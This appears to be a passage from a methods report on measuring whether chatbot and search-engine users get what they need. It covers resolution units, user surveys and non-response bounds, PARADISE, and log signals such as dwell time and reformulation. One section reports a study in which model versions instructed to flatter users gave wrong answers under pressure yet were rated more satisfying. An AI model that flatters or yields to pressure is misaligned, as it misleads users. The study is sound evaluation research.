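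| Needs per thread | Threads | Needs | Needs resolved | Threads with at least one resolved | Threads with all resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 2 |
| **Total** | **100** | **140** | **84** | **67** | **52** |

The same assistant therefore has a resolution rate of 52%, 60% or 67%. If the 84 resolved needs were distributed differently among these threads, the rate by thread could be as low as 44% or as high as 84%. Long threads are also more likely to count as resolved under the "at least one" rule, since each extra need is another chance to succeed, and less likely under the "all" rule.

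Linking threads also changes the result. Suppose that users raised ten of the unresolved needs again in later threads, where the assistant resolved them. Counting each of these needs once leaves 130 needs, of which 84 (65%) were resolved.

Piskala and colleagues use a stricter rule: a goal succeeds only if every turn in it succeeds. If an employee gets the right answer only after rephrasing a question, the goal still counts as a failure. If the ten first attempts each included a failed reply, this rule would reduce the 84 successes to at most 74, or 57% of 130. The rule is reasonable for measuring how smoothly an assistant works, but it underestimates how many people eventually get what they need. It also makes longer goals more likely to fail. Amazon's assistant succeeded on 78% of all goals and 66% of those with more than one turn, and some of that difference probably comes from the rule.

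The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between assistants. In Yan and colleagues' data, Gemini fully satisfied more intentions than Perplexity (77% versus 67%). But when the researchers scored each conversation by averaging its intentions, with half credit for partial success, Perplexity had the higher median score (1.0 versus 0.83). A published resolution rate is hard to interpret without the unit, the rule for conversations with several needs, and the number of needs per conversation.

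### Criteria for four kinds of need

Resolving a need requires correct information that is enough for the user's purpose, but what is enough depends on the kind of need. An evaluator could start with criteria like these, illustrated with questions the tenant might ask.

| Kind of need | Example | Resolved when the user has |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | How long do I have to claim? | The correct answer for their circumstances, precise enough to act on |
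| Procedure | How do I apply to the tribunal? | Every step they still have to take, in an order that works, including where to apply and by when |
| Decision | Should I claim or settle with the landlord? | The realistic options and the facts that could change the choice |
| Open exploration | What rights do tenants have in Scotland? | Enough understanding to reach a stated checkpoint, such as recognizing which rights affect them |

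When the user needs a procedure, the criteria should name the essential steps, because one missing step can matter more than ten correct ones. When the user needs help with a decision, the need can be resolved even if they don't follow the assistant's recommendation or make up their mind. The tenant might reasonably settle because they dislike conflict. The evaluator should judge whether the tenant had the relevant facts, not whether the choice later turned out well.

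Exploration is harder to judge because it has no single end state, and a long conversation may mean the user is learning a lot. In Jones and Klinkner's data, one user planning a wedding searched for "bridal dresses" one day and for a particular dress shop the next. The first search was probably successful if it helped the user reach the second, although it did not produce a final answer. An evaluator can set checkpoints, such as whether the user can now name the main options or ask a narrower question, and score the narrower questions by the criteria for facts, procedures or decisions. It is safer to report progress in exploration separately than to include it in a resolution rate, since the choice of checkpoint is partly arbitrary.

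### Partial answers and changing needs

Yan and colleagues give a complete answer 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and an incomplete one 0. This is convenient, but it counts two half-answered needs as one resolved need, even though half a procedure may be useless. Reporting the shares of complete, partial and incomplete answers separately avoids this problem. Partial credit should also depend on what the user can do with the answer. If the tenant learned the correct deadline but not where to apply, the need would be partly resolved, since they could look up the rest in time. The English deadline deserves no credit, because it gives the tenant a reason to stop looking.

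Yan and colleagues also told their model to treat follow-up questions that suggest partial understanding as grounds for a "partial" verdict. A model could easily apply this too widely, because a follow-up may come from a user who understood the answer and wants to go further. In Jin and colleagues' data, most messages built on an earlier task, and only 2.9% were attempts to redo or revise one.

Needs can also change during a conversation, as Belkin's account predicts. Sloan, Yang and Wang (2015), in *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding*, describe a search session that began with four queries about opinions on gun control and then moved to gun violence. Consecutive queries in the session shared 44% of their distinct words on average, but only 17% at that point. Such a drop can indicate where a need may have changed, but not why. *OnGoal* (2025) describes software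 for following such changes in writing tasks. It keeps a running list of the user's goals, merges new goals with similar old ones, and checks each reply against the list.

When a user changes their request, the reason for the change affects how to score it. If the user refines the request, the evaluator should judge the assistant against the latest version. If the user learns something and moves on to a question with different criteria for success, that is a second need, and the evaluator should score the first one separately. If the user lowers their demands because the assistant kept failing, the original need remains unresolved. Counting it as resolved would let an assistant improve its score by wearing people down. When the transcript does not make the reason clear, the evaluator should label it "unclear" rather than guess.

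### Needs that cannot or should not be met

A correct answer can resolve a need even if it is bad news, such as a missed deadline, but some questions cannot be answered. For example, nobody can know in advance exactly how much the tribunal will award the tenant. The best reply to that question would explain the possible range and what affects it. If that lets the tenant decide whether to claim, it resolves the decision even though the original question has no answer.

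When no reply could be sufficient, the evaluator can put the need in a separate category and record whether the assistant explained the limits honestly. If 14 of the 56 unresolved needs in the earlier example were impossible to meet, excluding them would raise the resolution rate from 60% to 84 / 126, or 67%. An operator could abuse this by labelling difficult questions impossible, so it should publish how many needs it excluded and why. Piskala and colleagues give questions outside an assistant's remit their own failure code, because the system was not built to answer them. That is useful for engineers, but the person who asked still left without an answer.

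Refusals need a similar distinction. Piskala and colleagues count a refusal as a failure if the assistant should have been able to help. Yan and colleagues' instructions exempt refusals on safety grounds from a "no" verdict but do not specify which verdict they should get. Counting a safety refusal as resolved would be misleading, since the user did not receive the information, but counting it as a failure would reward unsafe answers. A third label, "justified refusal", avoids both problems. The need behind the request may still be legitimate. If the tenant asks how to break into the landlord's email to prove that they paid the deposit, the assistant should refuse, but it could still resolve the need by suggesting bank records.

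### Who sets the criterion

Users, experts and operators can each decide what counts as resolved, and they may disagree about the same conversation. The tenant would call the need resolved, but an expert in Scottish housing law would not. An operator that built the assistant to explain English law might count the replies as correct, or treat the whole conversation as out of scope.

Users know their purpose best, but often don't state it. Jin and colleagues asked participants to record their private thoughts as they chatted. One inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a trip and received a standard checklist. The traveller privately thought the checklist was generic and didn't account for the conference they were going to, but asked only for a more structured breakdown. An outsider who read only the messages could easily have missed the complaint. An expert can tell whether the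 checklist is accurate, but might demand more detail than the traveller needs.

Operators should have a say in what their assistant covers. In Amazon's evaluation, the company's experts defined the goals and quality standards, and the researchers attributed disagreements between people and models partly to unclear guidance in those standards. But an operator benefits from a high score, so it should not be the only judge of whether users got what they needed.

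It makes sense for the user to state the purpose and for an expert to judge whether the information is correct and sufficient for it. The operator can define which needs are in scope, as long as it does so before seeing the results. Evaluators should record the user's and expert's verdicts separately instead of averaging them, because users who are satisfied with a wrong answer and users who are dissatisfied with a correct one need different remedies.

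## Asking users whether they got what they needed

The simplest way to find out whether users got what they needed is to ask them. Right after the assistant explains the six-year limit, the tenant from Glasgow might see "Did this answer your question?" or "How satisfied are you with this chat?" The tenant would answer either question favourably, but other users can answer the two differently. The results also depend on the rating scale, when the question is asked and which users reply.

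### Wording the question

Long before chatbots, Murfin and Gugelchuk built a survey for library reference desks on the theory that a well-designed form would let visitors report whether they found what they wanted separately from how pleased they were. Visitors and librarians at 15 academic libraries filled in matching forms for each of 531 enquiries. The visitors' form had a reliability of 0.89 out of 1, so its answers were consistent, though not necessarily correct.

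Less careful forms can produce contradictory answers. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems*, a review of library research, describes a 1977 study of the medical database MEDLINE in which some users called the service helpful even though their other answers showed they had not found it particularly useful. The review also gives a hypothetical example of a user who says a search was successful "in a way", even though it didn't find what they wanted. A form with only "yes" and "no" would probably record that as a yes.

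Ankeny (1991), in *Evaluating End-User Services*, compared satisfaction with success among 600 untrained users of online search services. According to the review, Ankeny found that a yes-no scale seemed to inflate success ratings, and used a much stricter test. A search counted as successful only if the user had found exactly what they wanted, was fully satisfied, and ticked none of ten listed reasons for dissatisfaction. This test excludes users who say yes out of politeness, but it would also count a search as failed if a tenant correctly learned that a deadline had passed and was angry about it. A measure of resolution should therefore leave out the satisfaction condition.

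A question about resolution should mention the user's purpose, for example "Do you now have the information you need for what you were trying to do?" If a thread contains several needs, the survey should ask about each by name. It also helps to ask "What will you do next?", because the answer can reveal a mistake that a yes would not. The tenant might write "wait for the landlord, then claim, I have six years", and someone who knows Scottish law could spot the mistake.

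### Choosing a scale

A five-point scale gives more detail than yes or no, but the points need definitions. In the study behind the *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, 115 people planned meals, gifts, trips and learning with an AI assistant and rated each reply. A 2 meant the reply was not sufficient for making a decision, a 4 meant it was helpful but could be better, and a 5 meant no obviously better reply existed. The lower ratings are partly about sufficiency, but the top ones compare the reply with an ideal one, so a user who has everything they need could reasonably choose 4 or 5.

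The participants gave 84% of the 8,060 rated replies a 4 or 5, so most of the useful detail was in the remaining 16%. For these, the questionnaire included a question about the main reason for the rating, such as too little detail or advice that was unusable in practice. That question takes little effort to add, and developers learn more from the answers than from a slightly lower average.

Averaging such scores also hides how they are distributed. If half the users choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Averaging assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, which Liu and Han dispute in *5 − 4 ≠ 4 − 3*. People also differ in how they use a scale. A simpler way to estimate a resolution rate is to offer "yes, completely", "partly", "no" and "I can't tell yet", and report the share of users who choose each. The last option matters because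 many people will not have tried the answer when the survey appears.

### When to ask, and whom

A survey at the end of the chat reaches people while they are likely to remember what they wanted, but some may already have forgotten. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) cites a finding that laboratory participants often forgot the requirements of their assigned task and so misjudged whether the system had completed it. People who bring their own problem have less reason to forget it, but when the chat ends they cannot yet know whether the answer will solve it.

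Asking again later allows for this, and can catch people who have come to regret advice they first rated well. The right delay depends on the need. Someone who asked for a recipe may know the result by the next evening. The tenant would still be waiting for the landlord after one week, so a survey then would probably get the same yes as before. After several months, the tenant might have applied to the tribunal and learned that the claim was too late. An evaluator can keep the first and later answers separate, since a change from yes to no suggests that the answer sounded right but failed. Some people will have forgotten the conversation or found the answer elsewhere by then, so the later survey should ask where they got the information they used.

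The evaluator also has to decide whom to ask. A survey that appears only when a user says thanks or clicks a button to close the chat misses users who give up and simply leave. It is better to sample needs at random from the log, including those in threads that stop abruptly, and then contact the users. This gives more weight to heavy users, which is correct for estimating the share of needs resolved. To find out how the typical user fares, the evaluator should sample users first and then one need from each.

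Researchers can avoid most refusals by paying participants, as the 115-person study did, but the participants then work on set tasks. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* warns that optional feedback in ordinary use is likely to lean towards conversations that went well.

### PARADISE

Even a complete set of satisfaction ratings leaves open how much they owe to success and how much to an easy conversation. In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a method for separating the two. They worked on spoken systems for tasks such as looking up train times, and as far as they knew, nobody had used satisfaction ratings to set the weights before. The method has six main steps:

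1. Write scenarios for users to carry out, such as finding an evening train from Turin to Milan.
2. List the information that the user and system must exchange (here the two cities, the part of the day and the departure time), with the correct value of each item. This list is the key.
3. Have people carry out the scenarios with different systems and fill in a satisfaction survey.
4. Compare the information exchanged in each conversation with the key to measure success.
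5. Count the costs of each conversation, such as its length or the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings.
6. Use linear regression to find the weights on success and cost that best predict the satisfaction ratings.

The result is a formula for the performance of a system or a single conversation:

performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success and α is its weight, while cᵢ is the i-th cost and wᵢ is its weight. Σ adds up the weighted costs before they are subtracted. N converts each measure to a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that the weights on measures in different units, such as seconds and utterances, are comparable.

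Success is a kappa score, calculated as follows:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of values that match the key, and P(E) is the share that would match by chance. In an invented example by Walker and colleagues, 79.5% of one system's values match and 7.9% would match by chance, so κ = (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777.

They then invent results for 16 users, eight with system A, which confirms each detail separately, and eight with the quicker system B. Regression gives a weight of 0.40 to success and 0.78 to repair utterances. It leaves out the total number of utterances, which rises and falls almost exactly with the number of repairs. Across the 16 users, κ averages 0.747 with a standard deviation of 0.348, and repairs average 18.53 with a standard deviation of 12.30.

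| | User 5 (system A) | User 6 (system A) | User 15 (system B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| κ | 1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Repair utterances | 10 | 36 | 18 |
| N(κ) | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.60 |
| N(repairs) | −0.69 | 1.42 | −0.04 |
| Performance | 0.83 | −0.82 | −0.61 |

For user 5, performance is 0.40 × 0.73 − 0.78 × (−0.69) = 0.83. User 6 also got all the right information, but only after a long, difficult conversation, and scores lower than user 15, who ended up with mostly wrong information. The comparison between systems shows the same pattern. Six of A's eight users got everything right, compared with four of B's, but average performance is −0.44 for A and 0.44 for B. The difference is not statistically significant with so few users, but a system can score higher under this formula even when fewer of its users get everything right.

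This is reasonable if the goal is to predict satisfaction, as it was for PARADISE, but a PARADISE score cannot serve as a resolution rate. An evaluator interested in resolution should report κ separately, since it is calculated from the key and not from the survey. If the key for the tenant's case included the country, κ would reveal the error whatever the tenant said. The questions people bring to a chatbot have no key, so someone would have to write one for each need. Walker and colleagues also note that κ treats all successful solutions alike, so a slow train counts for as much as an express.

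### Do the weights transfer?

Once an evaluator has the weights, PARADISE can predict satisfaction from logs without further surveys. This saves a lot of work if the weights also hold for other systems and users. Walker and colleagues warned against assuming that they do. In 2000, Walker and two co-authors tested this on 544 conversations with three telephone systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* reports the results as the share of variation in satisfaction that the formula explained.

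| Weights from | Tested on | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all conversations | The other 10% | 50% |
| Email system | Train system | 55% |
| Email system | Dialling system | 36% |
| New users | Experienced users of the dialling system | 4% |

The weights transferred fairly well between some systems, but the weights from new users were almost useless for experienced users. This would be a serious problem for a chatbot, whose users gain experience from month to month.

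*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, by Hajdinjak and Mihelič, found that the predictors of users' survey answers changed even within one project. The researchers ran two experiments with a weather service under development, with 76 and 68 users. In both, a person secretly interpreted the users' speech. That person also decided how to respond in the first experiment, while software did so in the second. When the researchers predicted the survey answers most relevant to how the system decided its responses, the formulas for the two experiments had no predictor in common.

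In the first experiment, the strongest predictor of overall satisfaction by far was how often the system said it had no data on what the user wanted. This made no significant difference in the second experiment. The formulas explained 58% of the variation in satisfaction in the first experiment and 26% in the second after the researchers removed about 10% of the observations as outliers, but 44% and 18% with those observations included. Success, measured by κ, could hardly have been a strong predictor in either experiment, because κ averaged 0.94 and 0.98 and so had little room to vary.

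The survey may be part of the problem. None of its eight questions asked whether the information was correct or sufficient. They asked about things like the pace of the conversation, whether the system understood users, whether it was easy to find the message they wanted, and whether they would want to use the system regularly. Hajdinjak and Mihelič cite an objection that adding up the eight answers makes sense only if they all measure the same thing. They recommend adding up only the answers about the part of the system under study.

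*Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, reports that researchers were using PARADISE much less by then, and mainly as a baseline for newer methods. It is still useful to separate success, cost and satisfaction as PARADISE does, but not to reuse weights from 1990s telephone systems.

### What users report about language models

Surveys about language models have mostly asked about satisfaction too. In *A User-Centric Multi-Intent Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) collected the User Reported Scenarios (URS) dataset. In February 2024 they asked people for five to ten real conversations with chatbots and the intent behind each. After quality checks, they had 1,846 cases from 712 people in 23 countries. Factual questions made up 31% and professional problems 29%. The rest were requests for advice, creative ideas, help with text, and leisure.

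This method has a big advantage over reading logs because users state their intent themselves. But they also choose which conversations to submit, so the dataset can't be used to estimate how often chatbots succeed. It is also of little use for judging whole conversations, because Wang and colleagues kept the first valid question from each and had GPT-4 score new answers to it from ten models. They acknowledge that this may penalize clarifying questions.

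GPT-4's scores were checked against satisfaction ratings from 420 participants, and the correlation was 0.95. The participants rated their general satisfaction with chatbots for each of the six intents, so the correlation is calculated from only six pairs of averages. It shows that people were less satisfied in the areas where GPT-4 gave lower scores, such as advice and leisure, but not whether GPT-4 would recognize a particular conversation that failed.

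The *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* describes the URS ratings differently, as satisfaction with individual sessions, so anyone reusing them should check which kind they have. Its best method for predicting these ratings with a smaller language model reached a correlation of only 0.28. The two figures come from different models and methods, but a large drop is plausible because predicting one person's rating is much harder than predicting the average for a category.

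Naveed and Fain (2026) give another reason not to substitute a satisfaction question for one about resolution. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, they tested four versions of the same language model with about 400 people. One was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two were instructed to flatter the user to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Yet participants found the accuracy-first version less satisfying and less respectful than the other three.

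Half of the participants discussed policy questions that have no agreed answer, so their lower ratings don't show that they disliked correct information. The other half used the assistant to improve two emails. Another language model graded the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. A developer who relied on the satisfaction ratings would still have rejected the version that best resisted pressure.

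### The people who don't answer

Suppose an operator sends a good question about resolution to 10,000 users, each with one need. Only 8% reply, and 80% of those say yes, which leaves 640 yeses, 160 noes and 9,200 users who did not answer. If all the users who did not answer would have said no, the true share of yeses is 640 / 10,000, or 6.4%. If they would all have said yes, it is (640 + 9,200) / 10,000, or 98.4%. The survey cannot narrow this range without further assumptions.

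In general, if a share r of users reply and a share p of those say yes, then

r·p ≤ true share of yeses ≤ r·p + (1 − r)

The range is as wide as the share of people who did not reply, here 92 percentage points. Sending the survey to a million users would not narrow it if 8% still replied. The usual margin of error for 800 replies, about 3 points either side of 80%, covers only random sampling error. It applies to all surveyed users only if the people who replied are like those who didn't.

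The 9,200 silent users would almost certainly not all give the same answer, so an evaluator can try less extreme assumptions. If between 40% and 80% of them would have said yes, the true share is between 43.2% and 80%. This range depends on the assumption, but readers can see the assumption and disagree with it.

Reweighting uses logged data on all users, including those who didn't reply. Suppose 4,000 users had short conversations and 6,000 had long ones, and most replies came from users with short conversations.

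| | Users | Replies | Said yes | Share of yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 4,000 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| Long conversations | 6,000 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **800** | **640** | **80%** |

Weighting each group by its number of users gives an estimate of 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%. This corrects for the shortage of replies from people with long conversations. The margin of error grows to about 4 points because 200 replies now represent 6,000 people.

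Reweighting works only if, within each group, the people who replied got what they needed about as often as those who didn't reply. That fails if users with long conversations tend to reply when things went well and leave without replying when they went badly. We can't tell from the log whether this is happening, and without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the success rate could still be anywhere from 6.4% to 98.4%. Dividing users into more groups, for example by topic or device, helps only if the characteristic used to divide them is related to both replying and success.

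Following up with a random sample of the users who didn't answer the survey gives direct evidence about them. The operator picks 400 of these 9,200 users at random and tries hard to reach them, with reminders, a payment or a phone call. Suppose 300 reply and 150 of them say yes. If the other 100 are similar, about half of all the users who didn't answer would say yes. Combining them with the 8% who did answer, 80% of whom said yes, gives an overall estimate of 0.08 × 80% + 0.92 × 50% = 52.4%.

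The operator can also drop the assumption about the last 100. If all of them would have said no, 37.5% of the 400 would be yeses, and if all would have said yes, 62.5% would be. The overall share is then between 40.9% and 63.9%, and allowing for chance adds about 4 points at each end. The 300 extra replies have narrowed the range from 92 points to about 32. The new range excludes the original 80%, and most of it is below the reweighted 66%.

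The selection has to be random, because 300 further volunteers would have the same problem as the first 800. The operator should also keep the wording and timing as close as possible to those of the first survey. If the follow-up arrives three weeks later, some people will have tried the advice, and a lower share of yeses may reflect what they learned rather than a difference between the two groups.

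### What users cannot report

Even if all 10,000 users replied honestly, their answers would show only how many believe they got what they needed. The tenant would say yes. *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* describes a health professional who may have said the same after searching MEDLINE for a medical procedure. The search found only records showing the procedure to be safe and missed records of deaths associated with it.

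The same review describes a 1988 experiment by Saracevic and Kantor that tested whether users' satisfaction reflects what a search finds and what it misses. Forty people each submitted a question from their own work, and nine professional searchers searched for material on each question. By combining the nine sets of results, the researchers could estimate how much relevant material each search had missed. Searches for highly satisfied users were about two and a half times as likely to have high precision, meaning that most of what they found was relevant. How much a search had missed made no significant difference to satisfaction. Users can see irrelevant results, but as Saracevic and Kantor put it, they "cannot tell what is missing".

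Asking the person who answered the question can also help. Bunge's *Gathering and Using Patron and Librarian Perceptions of Question-Answering Success* describes a programme that asked both visitors and librarians, and discusses the weaknesses of each as a source. A librarian may know of a better reference book that the visitor has never heard of. An assistant's view of its own answer would be less useful in the tenant's case, because the assistant did not know about Glasgow either.

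Users know best whether they understood the answer, what they intend to do with it and whether they are still looking. They can't always tell whether it was correct, even if they are asked much later. If the landlord returns the deposit after receiving the letter, the tenant may never apply for compensation or learn about the three-month limit, and may still say a year later that they got what they needed.

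## Inferring success from behaviour in search logs

Long before chatbots existed, search engine engineers learned to infer success from logs of what people did, because hardly anyone rates a page of search results. A search log records each query and each click on a result, with the time of each. It covers people who would never answer a survey, but it doesn't show why they acted as they did, and the same action can follow a success or a failure.

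| In the log | If the search succeeded | If the search failed |
|---|---|---|
| A click on a result | The page had what the user wanted | The title was misleading, or the result was simply at the top |
| A long visit to the page | The user was reading something useful | The user was hunting for an answer that wasn't there |
| A similar query soon afterwards | The user had learned something and wanted to go further | The first results were no help |
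| No click and no further query | The results page itself gave the answer | The user gave up |

To learn which reading is more often correct, researchers need searches with known outcomes. Some researchers asked the searchers whether they had succeeded, some paid people to replay searches and judge them, and a few gave searchers questions whose answers could be checked. The accuracy they report depends heavily on which method they chose.

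### Clicks and time on the page

A click shows only that a title and summary looked promising, since the user hasn't read the page yet. People also tend to click on results near the top, even irrelevant ones. Sirotkin (2012), in *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, reviewed experiments that suggest clicks are a weak guide to quality. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of results for the same query to see whether the one with more clicks also had the better grade from raters. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it fell to 0.19 when they excluded pairs in which one result had no clicks. Scholer and colleagues gave people result lists of controlled quality and five minutes to find as many relevant documents as possible. The number of clicks had no significant relationship with the quality of the list. In everyday searching, a better list may get fewer clicks,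 because the first page the user opens is enough.

Researchers therefore also look at dwell time, which is how long the user stays on the page. A common rule treats a visit of at least 30 seconds as a success and a return to the results within 10 or 15 seconds as a failure. Later papers often trace the link between long visits and satisfaction to *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* (Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, 2005). In that study, Microsoft employees used a browser that recorded their activity, and they rated both the pages they visited and their whole search sessions as satisfying, partly satisfying or not satisfying.

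According to Sirotkin's account of the results, a statistical model predicted the rating of a single page correctly 57% of the time. Always guessing "satisfying" would have been right 40% of the time. The model was right 56% of the time when it used only the time spent on the page and the way the user left it.

For whole sessions, Sirotkin reports that a model using both behaviour and the users' own ratings of individual pages predicted satisfaction with 70% accuracy. Without those ratings, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 56% for always guessing "satisfying". The experiment therefore gives some support to judging single pages from behaviour, but very little to judging whole sessions that way. Even with the page ratings, the model got three sessions in ten wrong, which fits the earlier evidence that ratings of single replies are an imperfect guide to the whole conversation.

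Sirotkin adds that a search engine's own log lacks much of what the special browser recorded. The engine can time a visit properly only if the user returns to the results, and returning was a sign of dissatisfaction.

A study at the Chinese search company Baidu, Liu, Zheng and Jia's *Behavior-Based Evaluation of Session Satisfaction* (2018), found more support for dwell time. Annotators replayed about 600 search sessions, opened the pages the user had opened, and rated the user's likely satisfaction on a four-level scale. The number of visits lasting at least a minute correlated with these ratings at 0.46. The number of queries correlated at only −0.12, because it rose between low and medium satisfaction and then fell between medium and high. Users who found the answer at once and users who gave up at once both made few queries.

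A user can spend a long time on a result without finding what they need. In *Beyond Clicks*, Hassan, Shi and colleagues (2013) describe someone who searched for "greenfield, mn accident" and spent 36 seconds on one of the results. The page was about an accident in 2010, but the user almost certainly wanted one that had happened the day before the search. The 30-second rule would count this search as a success, but the user's next query, "woman dies in a fatal accident in greenfield, minnesota", is evidence that it failed.

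### Searching again in other words

That second query is a reformulation, a new request for the same thing. Hassan, Shi and colleagues proposed a rule: if a user enters a similar query within about five minutes, the first one probably failed. They first checked the rule against clicks in a week of search logs. When the next query shared a word with the first, the first was 39% less likely than average to have received a click if the next came within five minutes, but 29% more likely if it came later. Someone who searches for "christmas crafts for kids" and later for "easy snowman christmas crafts" has probably just moved on to a related search.

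They then used about 6,000 pairs of consecutive queries to test several ways of predicting success. At least three annotators replayed each session and judged whether the first query had satisfied the user.

| Evidence used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Any click | 39% |
| A click with a visit of at least 30 seconds | 56% |
| A click with a visit of at least 50 seconds | 61% |
| The next query, ignoring clicks | 79% |
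| The next query and clicks together | 84% |

The published error rates imply that about 40% of the first queries in this test were satisfying. Always guessing "unsatisfied" would therefore have been right about 60% of the time, and none of the click rules clearly did better.

The 79% figure is impressive but probably inflated. The annotators could see the next query when they judged the first one, and a reformulation is an obvious reason to decide that the first query had failed. The prediction and the label therefore relied partly on the same evidence.

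When the software used the next query to classify the first as failed, the annotators agreed 98% of the time. They agreed only 65% of the time when it classified the first as successful, because many dissatisfied users don't rephrase their query. In the week of logs, a third of queries had no next query, so this method could not be used to classify them.

Recognizing a reformulation takes more than counting shared words. "Weather in new york city" and "hotels in new york city" share most of their words but express different needs. Someone who asks how tall one celebrity is and then asks about another may be satisfied both times. The researchers' best software split queries into phrases, allowed for misspellings and related words, and compared the two queries' search results. It identified reformulations correctly 87% of the time.

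### Struggling and exploring

A user who enters five related queries may be stuck or may be learning about a subject. In a separate set of 7,628 search tasks that users rated themselves, *Beyond Clicks* reports that success fell from 90% for tasks with one query to 71% for those with five. Most five-query tasks still succeeded, and the drop doesn't show that searching again does harm, because hard tasks need more queries. In successful tasks, the last query tended to differ more from the one before it, often because the user had picked up a new term from a page. One person looking for practice tests for the GRE, an admissions exam, saw the name "powerprep" on a page and searched for it.

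In *Struggling or Exploring?*, Hassan, White and colleagues (2014) studied 3,000 Bing sessions, each with at least three different queries on one subject, to separate the two kinds of long session. Judges labelled a session "exploring" if the user seemed to be learning about several sides of a topic, and "struggling" if the user seemed unable to find something specific. They labelled 40% exploring, 36% struggling, and 23% exploring with some struggle.

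Exploring and struggling searchers made almost the same number of queries, averaging 4.5 and 4.4, so the wording of the queries was more helpful for distinguishing them. Explorers' queries became less like their first one, while struggling searchers stayed close to theirs and replaced individual words. Explorers also clicked more from about the fourth query onwards and generally spent longer on the pages they opened.

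Users can struggle during a search and still succeed. The judges rated more than 75% of exploring sessions as fully successful, compared with fewer than half of struggling sessions, but they rated only a little over 15% of struggling sessions as complete failures. The judges saw only the log and the pages, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of about 0.6 for both judgments).

Odijk, White and colleagues (2015), in *Struggling and Success in Web Search*, looked at how struggling searches end. They collected nearly 7.5 million tasks in which the user made at least three queries and, after each of the first two, either clicked nothing or left every page they opened within ten seconds. They counted a task as successful if the user clicked on a result of the last query and did nothing more on the search engine for at least 30 seconds. By this rule, about 40% of the tasks succeeded. One user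 tried "us open", "us open golf" and "us open golf 2013 live", which had the wrong year, before "watch us open live streaming" led to a page that seemed to have the broadcast.

To check the rule, the researchers showed judges 175 pairs of tasks that began with the same query, one counted by the rule as a success and the other as a failure. Most of the judges agreed on which task had gone better in 142 pairs. They chose the task counted as a success in 68% of these, but the one counted as a failure in 25%. The last click is therefore an informative but often wrong sign of success, and 40% is a rough estimate. The rule also counts every task that ends without a click as a failure, although some of those users may have read the answer on the results page.

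### Leaving without a click

Good abandonment is when a user leaves without clicking because the results page already gave them what they needed, such as a weather forecast, a sports score or a celebrity's height. In 2009, Li, Huffman and Tokuda estimated that more than half of the queries without a click on phones, and about 30% on desktop computers, were potentially cases of good abandonment. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues point out that good abandonment is a problem for most measures of search satisfaction, because they rely on clicks and dwell time.

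An improvement to the results page can make click measures worse. *Beyond Clicks* gives the example of people who search for "chiropractor" and then "what is a chiropractor". If the search engine showed a definition for the first query, some of these users would get their answer straight away and stop searching. The share of queries with a long click could then fall even though more users had what they needed.

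Users who found their answer on the results page are hard to tell from those who gave up, since both leave the same record. An operator can look at people who normally keep clicking and rephrasing until they find what they need. If they suddenly begin to stop after one query of a certain type, the results page has probably started to answer such queries.

Search engines now also put AI-written answers above the links, which extends good abandonment from simple facts to questions that used to require reading several pages. An operator could show these answers to a random half of users and compare how many in each half search again. A drop would mean that more people stopped looking, but this might be because the answer was right or because it was wrong and convincing. If the tenant from Glasgow searched for the deadline and saw a clear summary of English law, they would have no reason to click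 or search again, which would count as an improvement in the experiment.

### Scoring the whole sequence

Each rule so far relies on one or two signals. Hassan, Jones and Klinkner (2010), in *Beyond DCG*, instead used the full sequence of the user's actions. They modelled a search as a Markov chain, in which the probability of each step depends only on the step before it. They built one chain from successful searches and another from failed ones, then classified a new search according to which chain gave its sequence of steps the higher probability.

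A small version with invented probabilities needs only queries, clicks and the end of the search.

| Step | Success chain | Failure chain |
|---|---|---|
| Query, then click | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Query, then another query | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Query, then end | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Click, then another click | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Click, then query | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Click, then end | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Suppose a user enters a query, clicks on a result, enters another query, clicks again and stops. Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives the likelihood under each chain:

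success: 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.0576

failure: 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.0240

The sequence is 2.4 times as likely under the success chain, so the model labels the search a success. If the user had stopped after the second query without clicking, the probabilities would be 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.006 for success and 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06 for failure, and the label would change to failure. The second query makes failure more likely in both cases, but the final click in the original sequence outweighs it.

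The invented numbers follow the pattern in the real data. Hassan, Jones and Klinkner found that the odds of a query leading to a click were 1.8 times as high in successful searches as in failed ones, while the odds of it leading to another query were half as high and the odds of it ending the search were a tenth as high. They also gave each step a distribution of times, so that a four-second visit would count differently from a two-minute one. The method predicted success with 82% accuracy and did better than models based on the relevance of the results. However, people other than the searchers labelled the searches and judged more than 70% of them successful, so always guessing success would also have been more than 70% accurate.

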